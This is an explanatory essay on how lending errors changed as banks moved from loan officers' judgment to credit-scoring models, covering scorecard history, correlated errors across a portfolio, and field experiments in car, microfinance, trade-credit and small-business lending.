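# How lending errors changed when banks replaced local credit judgment with models

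## How loans were judged, and how errors add up

Credit underwriting is deciding whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and on what terms. It requires predicting whether the borrower will repay. For most of the twentieth century, people who worked near the borrower made that prediction: loan officers at local banks, managers of finance companies' storefront offices, and mortgage underwriters with paper files. From the 1960s, lenders turned much of consumer credit over to credit scoring models. These are statistical formulas, fitted to past loans, that use facts about an applicant to estimate the chance of default. In the 1990s, lenders began using them for mortgages and small-business loans too.

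The formulas were cheap, fast and often more accurate than the people they replaced, but they also let a mistake spread further. A loan officer's blind spot leads to bad loans in one town, while a flawed formula leads to them wherever the lender does business. The same issue now arises in other fields as one AI system takes over decisions that many people used to make separately, and the record of it in lending goes back more than sixty years.

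### One application, judged twice

Suppose the owner of a hardware store asks for a loan to open a second shop. At a traditional bank, the loan officer has probably known the owner for years. *Information* (Liberti and Petersen, 2018), a survey of research on how lenders use what they know, describes an officer who spends several hours on the borrower's plans, weighs them against past dealings and a knowledge of local business, and then decides. Much of that knowledge was never written down. The officer may have learned some of it, such as how the owner treated suppliers during a bad winter, long before the owner asked for a loan.

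Officers also followed rules. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, recount how mortgage underwriters began with "knockout rules", which set upper limits on the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's value) and the debt-to-income ratio (monthly payments as a share of monthly income). Files that cleared every limit were easy to judge, but for marginal ones an underwriter had to decide whether, for instance, a large down payment made up for a heavy monthly payment. Underwriters learned to make these trade-offs from older underwriters and had little means of checking them, because mortgage defaults are rare and one person seldom saw enough of them to work out how much a given weakness mattered.

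Scoring starts long before the store owner applies. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) sets out the steps. The model builder draws a sample of past loans and records, for each, what the lender knew on the day of application and whether the borrower later defaulted. A rule of thumb asks for at least 1,500 defaults in the sample. From hundreds of candidate facts the builder keeps perhaps eight to fifteen. A logistic regression then finds the weights w that make a simple sum track the odds of repayment:

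log(odds of repayment) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the share of a credit limit already in use. The builder rescales the sum into convenient points. When the store owner applies, a clerk or a computer looks up the points for each answer and adds them, without counting anything the officer remembers about the bad winter. The lender approves the loan if the total reaches a set score, called the cut-off. *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (Fishelson-Holstine, 2004) gives the example of a lender that sets its cut-off where the odds of repayment are 20 to 1, which means that about one borrower in 21 at that score defaults.

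Freddie Mac, which with Fannie Mae is one of the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, gave underwriters a one-page scoring worksheet in the mid-1990s. Its points stood for risk, so a low total was good, and a loan passed with 15 or fewer. Foote and colleagues ran three invented loans through it:

| Loan | Loan-to-value | Credit score | Debt-to-income | Cash reserves | Interest rate | Total |
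|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: 0 | over 790: −16 | over 50.5%: +30 | 2–3 months: 0 | fixed: 0 | 14, pass |
| B | 90%: 0 | 640: +17 | below 32.6%: 0 | 2–3 months: 0 | fixed: 0 | 17, fail |
| C | 99.5%: +13 | over 790: −16 | 50.5%: +18 | 5 months: −6 | adjustable: +6 | 15, pass |

*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that manual guidelines of the time typically capped debt payments at 36 percent of income, with some room for discretion. A lender applying that cap strictly would have rejected loans A and C and passed loan B. The worksheet reverses all three results because a strength in one column can offset a weakness in another.

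People still made some of the decisions. Under automated underwriting, software applies a model and fixed rules to approve, refuse or refer applications, and a person judges those it refers. A lender can also allow overrides, in which a person approves or refuses an application against the model's recommendation.

### From ledger cards to credit bureaus

Lenders scored applicants with points before they had statistics to support the scores. Kiviat (2019) describes early schemes that gave professionals more points than laborers and homeowners more than renters. The designers chose some of these characteristics because they saw them as signs of moral fiber. In 1941 David Durand, a doctoral student, applied a statistical technique to installment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies. According to Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, it is unclear how much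 lenders took from Durand's study, and the version of scoring that spread came from a business.

William Fair and Earl Isaac, two operations researchers in California, founded Fair Isaac in 1956. The firm wrote to fifty large lenders to explain scoring, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. By 1958 Fair Isaac had installed the first commercial scorecards there. These were physical cards that clerks could use without calculators because the method needed only addition.

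Building a scorecard took a lot of work. Retired staff told Poon about photographing handwritten ledger cards in strip-mall loan offices, and about the women who worked from home turning the entries into codes for punch cards. The analysts also had to decide what counted as a bad loan. Lenders disagreed about this, and the definition could be anything from one missed payment to three months without any. A loan officer could decide such questions case by case, but with a scorecard an analyst decided them once for every clerk who used it.

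Fishelson-Holstine, a Fair Isaac vice president, reports that scoring cut delinquencies by as much as 20 to 30 percent at the same volume of lending. That figure comes from a seller of scoring systems, but buyers evidently found it credible. Fishelson-Holstine also reports that by the end of the 1970s, 60 percent of the largest American banks and 70 percent of finance companies used scoring for at least one type of credit.

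Fair Isaac built each of these early models from one lender's files, for about $32,000, and held that it would work only for that lender's customers. The same person could therefore be a good risk under one company's model and a poor one under another's, and a flaw in one model affected only the company that used it. That changed when Fair Isaac began to build models from the files of credit bureaus, which collect payment records from many lenders. In 1989 it released the general-purpose score that the industry came to call FICO, and competing lenders could then buy scores from the same few models.

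Mortgage lenders were slow to adopt credit scores, partly because a house secures the loan and many doubted that a score designed for unsecured debt would predict default on it. In July 1995 Freddie Mac urged them to use FICO scores, with a basic review above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and caution below 620. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae introduced automated underwriting systems around the same time. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that lenders ran under a quarter of eligible loans through the two systems in early 1997, just over 60 percent by 2001, and about two-thirds of all US mortgage originations in 2023. Small-business lenders were also starting to use scoring, which Mester (1997), in *What's the point of credit scoring?*, describes as new to that field. Fair Isaac said reviewing a small-business application took half an hour, down from 8 to 12 hours.

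### What a bank can pass upward

The officer and the scorecard use different kinds of information. Hard information is facts about a borrower that a lender can record as numbers and send unchanged to someone else, such as income or missed payments, so the person who decides on a loan need never meet the person who collected the information. Soft information is difficult to record or pass on, such as a loan officer's impression of an owner's character. Liberti and Petersen treat the two as ends of a scale, and point out that putting a number on something does not make it hard. An officer can rate an owner's honesty at 3 out of 5, but head office can use the rating only if a 3 means the same thing there.

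Turning soft information into hard information loses some of it. In the nineteenth century, American credit agencies gathered local opinion about merchants and condensed it into published ratings for distant sellers. For an extra fee, subscribers could read the detailed report at the agency's office. These reports predicted business failures better than the ratings did, according to Carruthers and Cohen, cited by Liberti and Petersen.

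Lenders accepted such losses partly to save money. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein 2000, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002) adds another reason, which is that large banks can discourage loan officers from getting to know borrowers. Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock who comes to believe that a company president is honest and careful, but cannot prove it to a superior in a report. If the officer runs an independent bank, that hardly matters, because the officer has money to lend and can act on the belief. In a large bank, head office may decide that prospects look better in Tulsa and move the money there. The officer's work in Little Rock then goes to waste, and an officer who expects this will do less of it.

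In the model behind the argument, an officer has two units of capital and two projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. A good project returns g₁ on one unit and g₂ on two, and a bad project returns b₁ on one unit. An officer who has not researched the projects gives each of them one unit and expects a return of g₁ + b₁. An officer who has researched them can put both units into the good project whenever the other is bad, and expects (g₂ + g₁ + b₁)/2. The research is worth the difference, (g₂ − g₁ − b₁)/2. If g₁ = 10, g₂ = 16 and b₁ = 2, research raises the expected return from 12 to 14, a gain of 2. If head office takes the capital away half the time, for reasons unconnected with these two projects, the expected gain falls to 1.

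Hard information reverses the effect. An officer who can document that a borrower is good can argue for more money to lend, so a large bank gets more research out of its officers and can still move capital between towns. But Stein shows that officers in a hierarchy may put too much effort into gathering information they can report, when inquiries that are harder to document would have served the bank better.

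The evidence Stein gathers fits the theory, but much of it would fit other theories too. Small-business lending tended to fall after large banks bought small ones, and other local banks picked up many of the dropped loans, which suggests that they were not simply bad loans. Cole, Goldberg and White give more direct evidence of the mechanism. They found that banks with more than $1 billion in assets decided mainly on standard measures from financial statements, while small banks relied more on their impression of the borrower's character. However, Liberti and Petersen list several studies in which loan officers' discretion did not improve decisions.

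### Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and missing evidence

A wrong approval is a loan to someone who then defaults, and a wrong refusal is a loan denied to someone who would have repaid. Moving the approval cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better prediction reduces both.

A lender can judge a loan well and still make a wrong approval. If the odds of repayment are 20 to 1, a lender who knows those odds exactly will still be wrong on about one approval in 21. It therefore helps to look at the error in the estimate, which is the chance of default the decider assigned minus the true chance. Bias is error that leans in one direction across many cases. Scatter is variation in how similar cases are judged, either between deciders or by one decider from day to day.

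In Fishelson-Holstine's example of bias, people tend to count being young, being new to a job and not owning a house as separate weaknesses, although the three overlap heavily. According to the Federal Reserve Board, scatter arises because officers with different experience look at different factors and make different trade-offs among them. A scoring model has no such scatter, since the same inputs always produce the same score. It can still be biased, and because it is consistent, the bias affects every similar applicant.

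Lenders have trouble measuring these errors because they see repayment only for the applicants they approved, a gap in the evidence called selective outcomes. Wrong approvals show up in the accounts, but a lender that turns away too many renters has no record showing that they would have repaid. The gap also biases the models. Suppose officers lent to renters only when something unrecorded, such as a reputation for thrift, counted in their favor. The renters in the files would repay well, and a model fitted to those files would rate renters too highly once renters without that reputation began to apply.

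Freddie Mac found a partial way around the problem in the mid-1990s. It had already bought about 1,000 loans when its quality reviewers found that their risks fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them on the worksheet in a few hours, and underwriters spent six months re-rating all 1,000. Each method passed about half. Because Freddie Mac owned the loans either way, it could track the ones that each method would have refused. Over three years, Foote and colleagues report, the loans that failed on the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that passed. The loans that the underwriters rejected did about as well as the ones they accepted. Many of those rejections would have been mistakes that an ordinary lender would never have discovered. The test was still incomplete, because some lender had already approved each of the 1,000 borrowers.

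### How errors add up

A bank stands or falls on its whole portfolio, where the errors in single loans can cancel. Take n officers, each responsible for an equal share of a lender's loans. Each officer's estimate of the default rate is off by some amount, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of s percentage points. The errors of any two officers have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rs², all divided by n²:

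variance = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The term (1 − r)/n shrinks as the number of officers grows, while r stays the same. The term r represents shared error, the part of a mistake that is common to many decisions and so does not cancel out across them.

Suppose s is 5 points, n is 400, and the lender has 40,000 loans. The last column below converts one standard deviation of the average error into the number of defaults above or below what the lender expected.

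| Deciders | s | r | Standard deviation of the average error | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 officers, independent | 5 | 0 | 0.25 points | 100 |
| 400 officers, partly alike | 5 | 0.2 | about 2.25 points | 900 |
| 400 officers, identical errors | 5 | 1 | 5 points | 2,000 |
| One model | 3 | 1 | 3 points | 1,200 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes the spread nine times as wide as it would be under independence. Hiring more officers would barely narrow the spread. Forty officers would bring it to 2.35 points, and an infinite number only to 2.24.

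The model in the last row is more accurate than an officer on each loan, with a typical error of 3 points against 5. On the whole portfolio it is less accurate than the officers at r = 0.2, because it makes the same error on every loan. The difference is larger for large errors. If the errors follow a normal curve, the model underestimates the portfolio's default rate by 5 points or more about 4.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.3 percent for the officers.

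The ranking depends on these illustrative values. The officers keep their advantage only while r stays below about 0.36, the square of 3/5. They also lose it if they share a bias of 2 points in the same direction, which raises their root-mean-square error on the portfolio from 2.25 to 3.01, about the same as the model's. The example also puts the model at a disadvantage by assuming that its error is identical on every share of the loans. A real model may be too harsh on one group and too lenient on another. If the correlation between its errors on different shares fell below about 0.56, the model would be more accurate on the portfolio as well.

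r was never zero for loan officers, because their judgments drew on shared guidelines. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that the published guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had long been an industry benchmark, even for loans that lenders meant to keep. Those guidelines gave a good deal of weight to the debt-to-income ratio, which turned out to add little to predictions of default. Underwriters across the country were therefore making the same mistake by hand before lenders used software. Early versions of Fannie Mae's system mostly automated the same rules.

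Other habits had the same effect. The Minneapolis Fed's *Small business loans, small banks and a big change in technology* observed in 1997 that a large bank may require every loan to meet financial tests that are easy to report, because it can't watch distant officers closely. Officers at different banks also read the same credit files, which cover roughly nine in ten American adults, according to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023). A false entry can mislead an officer as easily as it can mislead a model, although an officer who studies the file has some chance of noticing it. People also copy one another. Liberti and Petersen cite a model by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in which people who can see earlier decisions, but not the reasons for them, set aside their own information and follow the crowd.

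Across a whole market, the deciders in the formula are the lenders' models, and r depends on how similar those models are. The extreme case is monoculture, in which many lenders rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes.

### Errors by deciders and defaults by borrowers

Correlated errors by deciders differ from default correlation, which is the tendency of borrowers to default together. Suppose a lender correctly estimates that each borrower in a mill town has a 5 percent chance of default. If the mill closes, a third of them may default within the year because they all depended on one employer, even though the lender's estimate was right. Now suppose the borrowers have nothing in common, and a model estimates each one's chance of default at 2 percent when it is really 5. Of 40,000 borrowers, about 2,000 will default in an ordinary year, when the lender expected 800.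 A lender can protect against a mill closure by lending in many towns and against a model's error by using several independent deciders, but neither measure protects against the other problem.

Shared lending rules can still make borrowers more likely to default at the same time. Freddie Mac's system allowed larger loans relative to income than the old guidelines had. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices in a ZIP code rose by an extra 1.8 percent over three years for each standard deviation increase in the market share of the system's early adopters. They also found that prices in different counties moved more closely together where lenders relied on the same underwriting systems. When prices fall, some borrowers owe more than their house is worth, and those who then lose their income cannot pay off the loan by selling. A lending rule that moves prices in many counties at once can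 therefore raise default correlation among borrowers who live far apart.

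## Car loans: human underwriters against algorithms in ordinary times

Some of the best evidence that models make fewer mistakes than people comes from car loans. High-risk car borrowers default often, many within two years, so researchers soon learn which loans were bad. Two American lenders also changed their methods in ways that allow a fair comparison. One introduced scoring at all its dealerships in the same month, and the other left it to chance whether a person or an algorithm judged each application.

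### A used-car lender adopts scoring

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, studied a company that sold used cars to people with poor credit and financed the purchases. Their 2009 draft, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, reports that the average applicant's household earned about $28,000 a year, almost a third of applicants had no bank account, and most had FICO scores below 600. Buyers paid close to 30 percent interest on cars that were typically five to seven years old. About 35 percent of the loans defaulted in the first year, and borrowers repaid fewer than 40 percent of them in full.

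Until the end of June 2001, dealership staff asked applicants about their income, work and debts, and left much of what they heard unrecorded. The company did not look at credit bureau files, and it required every buyer to put down at least $600. It then began to run bureau data through its own scoring model, because standard scores cover the whole population and this lender needed to distinguish people in temporary difficulty from people who would never pay. Head office set each applicant's minimum down payment by score, up to $1,500 for the riskiest, and let applicants with better scores finance newer cars. Interest rates barely varied with the score, because most loans were at or near the state's legal maximum.

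Einav and colleagues compared loans made in 2000 with loans made between July 2001 and June 2002. Applicants in 2000 had no scores, so the researchers sorted everyone in both periods into risk groups by income and debt-to-income ratio, matching the company's later ratings as closely as they could. Among these applicants, those with more debt tended to be lower risk, presumably because their debt meant another lender had trusted them. The debt-to-income caps that mortgage underwriters used would have tended to exclude the safer applicants here.

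Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on an average principal of about $9,000. The gain was similar for risky and safe buyers but came about differently:

| Change per buyer | High-risk buyers | Low-risk buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Down payment | +$309 | +$234 |
| Loan payments received | +$1,021 | about +$950 |
| Recovered after default | about +$60 | +$306 |
| Cost of the car to the company | +$184 | +$431 |
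| Profit | +$1,205 | +$1,059 |

Higher down payments kept many high-risk applicants from buying. Before scoring, almost one in four of them bought a car, and that share then fell by more than half. The default rate among high-risk buyers fell from 70 to 62 percent. Low-risk applicants bought and defaulted at about the same rates as before, but they took larger loans for better cars. At these interest rates, larger loans to fairly safe borrowers were very profitable.

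Fewer errors explain only part of the $1,000. The price of the cars that low-risk buyers chose rose by $1,125 while their cost to the company rose by $431, so the company was also earning a wider markup. Among high-risk applicants, scoring reduced wrong approvals but also shut out people who would have repaid. Suppose that 24 of every 100 bought a car before scoring and 11 afterwards. At the default rates above, the number of buyers who defaulted fell from about 17 to 7, and the number who repaid fell from about 7 to 4. The company lost those three good borrowers by asking for cash they did not have, not by refusing them outright. As a result, its profit per high-risk applicant fell slightly before counting the roughly $1,000 that each sale cost in selling, handling and collection, and rose by $105 after counting it.

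A before-and-after comparison can include the effects of changes other than credit scoring. The economy weakened between the two periods, and the number of applicants fell by 12 percent. However, controlling for local unemployment and house prices made the estimated gain larger, and profits rose at every dealership, which a local layoff or a new competitor could not explain. The model's effect is harder to separate from that of the rules introduced with it. In early 2001 the company had briefly used a simple income cut-off to determine down payments. Its results in those months were between those under the old system and those under credit scoring, so some of the gain was available without a scoring model.

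### Did the dealerships become more alike?

Before credit scoring, the top third of dealerships earned about $1,000 more per sale than the bottom third, although their applicants looked similar. If the gap came partly from differences in how well managers judged customers, a common score should have narrowed it by helping the weakest dealerships most. A score would not have narrowed a gap caused by differences in how well managers collected payments.

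In their 2009 draft, Einav and colleagues found that the gap in profits between dealerships stayed as wide as before or grew slightly, and they concluded that the dealerships probably differed in how they collected on loans. According to its abstract, the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, finds instead that scoring narrowed that gap and may have made up for differences in the quality of local information.

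Both versions cover the same episode and report the same overall gain, so the finding most likely changed because the authors analyzed the data differently. In the draft, weaker dealerships gained slightly more in a simple comparison, but the pattern disappeared once the authors controlled for buyers' characteristics and local economic conditions. Even the simple pattern is ambiguous, because a dealership that had bad luck in 2000 would probably have improved anyway. The published finding deserves more weight because it went through review, but it is weak evidence that scoring greatly reduced local variation.

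### A random draw for each application

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) has a stronger design. Starting in 2013, a large American car lender randomly assigned each application to either a human underwriter or an algorithm that made the whole decision. According to a 2021 presentation by Jansen and colleagues, the lender assigned about 2 million applications this way, which led to about 140,000 loans. Neither the dealers nor the borrowers knew about the random assignment.

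The algorithm was simple. According to the online appendix to the paper by Jansen and colleagues, human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted loans into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The algorithm put the risk factors into an equation that the lender had fitted by regression, much like the scorecards of the 1950s. It could therefore distinguish between borrowers whom the guidelines put in the same tier.

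Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit than those underwritten by humans, and their default rate was 6.8 percent lower. In absolute terms, the human underwriters' loans earned 26.4 percent on the money invested, and the algorithm's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The default rate was about 23.5 percent for the human underwriters' loans and 1.6 points lower for the algorithm's. The algorithm's loans also carried interest rates 0.44 points higher, although lenders usually have to accept riskier borrowers to charge more. Fewer than 19,000 of the loans had reached the end of their original terms when the data ended in July 2019, so the profit figures rely heavily on forecasts of later payments. Among the loans that had, the profit gain was 2.5 points, nearly the same.

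Experienced underwriters did worst on difficult files, where one might expect their judgment to help most. The algorithm's advantage in profit was 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. It was 3.6 points for the borrowers with the most debt relative to income and 1.3 for those with the least. The researchers also measured each loan's complexity by how far off a forecast of its default was likely to be. On simple, low-risk loans, the two methods performed about equally well. As complexity rose, the human underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady.

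The gap was also large where underwriters had a reason to make a bad loan. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125 percent of the car's value. Dealers offered each loan to several lenders, so a higher rate made the lender more likely to lose the loan to a competitor. Underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, according to Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference. Their loans bunched just below 125 percent, and those loans were about 8 points more likely to default within three years than the algorithm's loans at the same level. The algorithm's profit advantage there was 7.5 points. The underwriters may have judged these borrowers correctly and lent to them anyway, since they could earn money by approving a loan that was bad for the company.

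Indarte asked whether underwriters' pay could also explain the results on complex loans. Such loans might be easier to fit to the guidelines. If so, underwriters might be as able as the algorithm, and the lender could close the gap by paying them differently. Indarte suggested testing whether underwriters beat the algorithm at maximizing their own pay. Underwriters also received quarterly pay based on how their loans performed, which partly aligned their interests with the lender's.

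Indarte also wanted data on rejected applicants, to check whether the draw had really been random, but the researchers did not have them. In their published appendix, they control for the day of the week and month in which each loan was made, and the gain is still 2.4 points. The missing data also limit what the experiment can show about errors. Only about 7 percent of applications became loans. The lender lost some of the rest to competitors at auction and refused others. The two methods produced similar numbers of loans and the algorithm's defaulted less, which is good evidence that it made fewer wrong approvals. The experiment can't show whether it also made fewer wrong refusals, because nobody knows how the refused applicants would have done.

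In the experiment, the car lender's algorithm made its decisions at the same time as the human underwriters, so it had no hindsight, unlike the algorithms in many comparisons made after the fact. Wang, an economist who defended loan officers in *American Banker*, pointed out that an algorithm built with the data available when a loan was made would probably do worse than one built later.

### Committees that saw a score

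Many lenders use a model to advise their staff rather than replace them. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested this approach at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that made small unsecured loans to tiny businesses. Few of its borrowers had audited accounts, so a loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then discussed the application. If the committee could not decide, it passed the case to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information.

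A consulting firm had built a score from the same application files. Some of the inputs were the officers' impressions, such as how well organized a business seemed. During a four-month pilot in eight branches, a research assistant sat in on the committee meetings and used a random number to decide whether the committee would see the score. The pilot covered about 1,400 applications.

Committees failed to reach a decision on 11 percent of applications when they had no score. That share fell by 4.6 percentage points, or more than 40 percent, when they had one. Committees with a score also spent about 45 seconds longer per application, up from an average of 4.7 minutes, mostly on the harder cases.

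Paravisini and Schoar wanted to know why the score helped, since it contained no facts that the committees lacked. They asked some committees to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, which the committees knew would appear immediately afterwards. About three-quarters of the increase in decisions came at this provisional stage. The committees apparently worked harder, or were more willing to commit themselves, because they knew their judgment could soon be checked against the score.

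The evidence that the committees' decisions also became more accurate is weaker. In the randomized comparison, seeing a score had no clear effect on defaults. When the researchers compared the pilot branches with similar branches elsewhere, defaults within a year were 1.2 percentage points lower, from a base of 9.5 percent, but the estimate was only marginally significant. Returns also varied less from loan to loan in the pilot branches. The trial is a poor test of decisions to approve or refuse loans, because officers had screened out weak applicants before the committees met. Without a score, committees rejected only 0.3 percent of the applications they decided, and their work was mostly setting the size of the loan.

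By the third month, committees were deciding as many applications without the score as with it. Paravisini and Schoar think the committees had learned to infer the score from the file. If so, the score was useful even when committees didn't see it, but this learning could also spread the model's mistakes. Committee members who judge borrowers as the model does are less likely to notice when it is wrong.

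### Suppliers that could adjust the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, instead studied lenders that already relied on a model. The lenders were 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later, a form of lending called trade credit. All used a platform whose neural network gave each customer a credit score and a recommended credit limit. The researchers gave half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit based on what they knew. In the 2019 draft, *Machine + Man*, suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18 percent more than the others did.

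Customers of suppliers with the slider went on to pay more promptly, and the credit risk of those suppliers' portfolios improved. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other firms, suppliers with the slider did no better than suppliers without it. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider increased credit risk but also brought in more orders. The model predicted late payment, but the suppliers also wanted to sell goods, so some of what looks like poor credit judgment may have been a deliberate choice to accept more risk for more sales.

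Costello and colleagues attribute the gains on obscure firms to private knowledge that the model lacked. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubted this because the departures from the model were concentrated among newer customers, about whom a supplier would have had little time to learn, and appeared larger for public companies than for private ones. The slider may have helped partly by making suppliers look at their credit limits more carefully.

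More recent work also suggests that people improve on a model only under certain conditions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender that let an AI model decide alone from 2021 until mid-2023. The lender then returned the final decision to loan officers, who now see the model's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used soft information and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI recommendation than when encouraged to accept it.

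### Replacement compared with advice

These experiments do not settle whether a lender should replace its underwriters with a model or advise them with one, because the comparisons differed. The car lender tested underwriters against an algorithm and never let them work together. The Colombian bank never let the score decide alone, so its committees might have done better or worse than the score would have. The suppliers all had the model, and only their freedom to depart from it varied.

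Replacing the car underwriters removed the incentive created by commission and the need to weigh a dozen risk factors by eye. An advisory score would have helped them weigh those factors, but they could still have favored loans just below 125 percent. The results suggest that an override is worth keeping where the person knows something missing from the model's data, as some suppliers may have known about firms with no public record. Giving every underwriter an override brings back inconsistent decisions and conflicts of interest on loans where the underwriter knows nothing extra.

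### One model and a few good years

Random assignment measures an average difference well, but it reveals little about errors shared across loans. The car lender's experiment covered many thousands of loans but only one algorithm. If that algorithm had been too optimistic about every borrower, that would have counted as one mistake, however many loans it affected. The model in the previous section's example had a 4.8 percent chance of underestimating the default rate by 5 points or more, so a trial of one such model would have about a 95 percent chance of not encountering an error that large, and adding loans would not change that. To measure shared error, researchers would need to observe many separately built models, or one model through many different periods.

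Indarte asked how widespread algorithmic underwriting would affect competition and financial stability, which no experiment inside one company can answer. All but the trade-credit experiment changed the method at a single lender while its competitors carried on as before. The trade-credit experiment had 428 suppliers as lenders, but it had the same limitation because they all used one neural network. A mistake in the network's scores would have affected suppliers with and without the slider, so it would largely have canceled out when the two groups were compared.

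The good results also come mostly from calm periods. The Colombian pilot lasted four months, and the car lender's data cover 2013 to mid-2019, when the American economy was growing. The used-car company lent through the mild recession of 2001. Average local unemployment during the first year of a loan rose from 3.7 percent for the earlier loans to 5.6 percent for the later ones, and profits still went up. But every dealership was using the score by then, so its results cannot be compared with those of human underwriters in the same recession. Khoei's *When Models Fail* uses a harsher test, the COVID-19 pandemic, to examine how automated underwriting of car loans performs when the data behind it become less certain.

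## Small-business loans: what happened to soft information

Small firms are much harder to compare than car buyers with poor credit, who resemble one another enough for a model to learn from them. A corner grocery and a software start-up may both ask a bank for $50,000, and neither is likely to have standardized accounts or traded bonds. Most of what a bank knows about such a firm is soft information, which loan officers find hard to record or pass on. If scoring discards valuable information, the loss should be largest in this market.

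### Scoring the owner instead of the firm

Lenders long thought small firms were too varied to score. Analysts got around this problem by scoring the owner. *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* (Berger, Frame and Miller, 2002) reports that analysts had found that an owner's personal credit history strongly predicted whether the business would repay. Households vary less than the businesses they run, and credit bureaus already held the owners' credit records.

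Fair Isaac released its first small-business model in 1995, based on more than 5,000 applications that 17 large banks had received over five years. The sample was small by the standards of consumer scoring, where the rule of thumb is to have 1,500 defaults. About 30 percent of 5,000 applicants would have had to default to supply that many. Some products required little more than the firm's industry code and checking balance, while others used full financial statements. A few large banks, such as Wells Fargo, built their own models, but most bought scores from a vendor and paid a fee for each one. Banks that bought from the same vendor also shared any errors in its model, such as misjudging the risk of lending to restaurants.

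### More loans, at higher prices

In January 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta telephoned the lead banks of 190 of the 200 largest American banking organizations to ask whether they used credit scoring for small-business loans, and 99 answered. Berger and colleagues matched the answers to Federal Reserve data on individual loans and compared banks that had used scoring for at least a year with banks that had never used it.

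In 1997, banks that used credit scoring held about 37 percent more of their assets in business loans under $100,000 than other banks did, although with only 41 banks in the comparison, this estimate was only marginally significant. Scoring banks also rated these loans as riskier and charged 0.32 percentage points more for them, compared with an average premium over Treasury rates of 4.5 points. This was probably because scoring let them lend to firms they would previously have refused, and these firms paid more than established customers. Scoring banks had charged 0.25 points less than other banks in 1995 and 0.08 points more in 1996, which is consistent with their first passing on some savings to existing customers and then lending to riskier ones.

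Berger and colleagues contrast "rules" banks, which bought their scores and used them to set loan terms and decide approvals automatically, with "discretion" banks, which built their own models and treated the score as one input among several. The table compares each group with banks that did not score. Its figures for both groups are estimates for a bank that had used scoring for three years.

| Loans | Amount of lending | Interest rate | Risk rating |
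|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000, all scoring banks | +37% | +0.32 points | riskier |
| Under $100,000, rules banks | +106% | +0.37 points | riskier |
| Under $100,000, discretion banks | no clear change | +1.99 points | safer |
| $100,000 to $250,000, all scoring banks | no clear change | −0.14 points | safer |

Only one bank in the survey let a score approve or refuse the larger loans automatically. Scoring was therefore associated with safer lending where people still made the decision, but with more and riskier lending where the score decided. Banks that left the decision to loan officers may have charged high prices because they had to pay for both a score and an officer's review.

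The comparison does not show that automation caused the extra risk, because a bank that wanted to grow quickly had reason both to automate and to accept weaker borrowers. The risk ratings were also the banks' own opinions when they made the loans, and the study did not track which loans defaulted.

### Cheaper decisions and distant borrowers

DeYoung, Glennon and Nigro (2006), in *Borrower-Lender Distance, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Small Business Loans*, did follow loans to default. They began with a model in which lenders make mistakes for two reasons: their information is imperfect, and they don't always act on it correctly. Let p be the chance that the information marks a good applicant as good, and q the chance that it marks a bad applicant as good. Let a be the chance that the lender approves someone marked as good, and b the chance that it approves someone marked as bad.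 Then:

chance of approving a good applicant = pa + (1 − p)b

chance of approving a bad applicant = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose a local officer has fairly good information (p = 0.8, q = 0.2) but acts on it inconsistently (a = 0.9, b = 0.1). The officer approves 74 percent of good applicants and 26 percent of bad ones. Suppose instead that the bank uses a score based on worse information (p = 0.75, q = 0.25) but follows it every time (a = 1, b = 0). The bank approves 75 percent of good applicants and 25 percent of bad ones. It makes slightly fewer errors of both kinds, even though it has lost some information.

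Scoring also changes which loans are worth making. Suppose a small loan earns the bank $3,000 if the firm repays and costs it $20,000 if the firm defaults. If reviewing and processing each loan costs $1,500, the bank breaks even when 6.5 percent of borrowers default. If scoring cuts that cost to $200, the break-even default rate rises to 12.2 percent. A bank that adopts scoring may see more defaults without judging anyone less accurately, because it can now lend profitably to borrowers who were once too risky to justify an officer's time.

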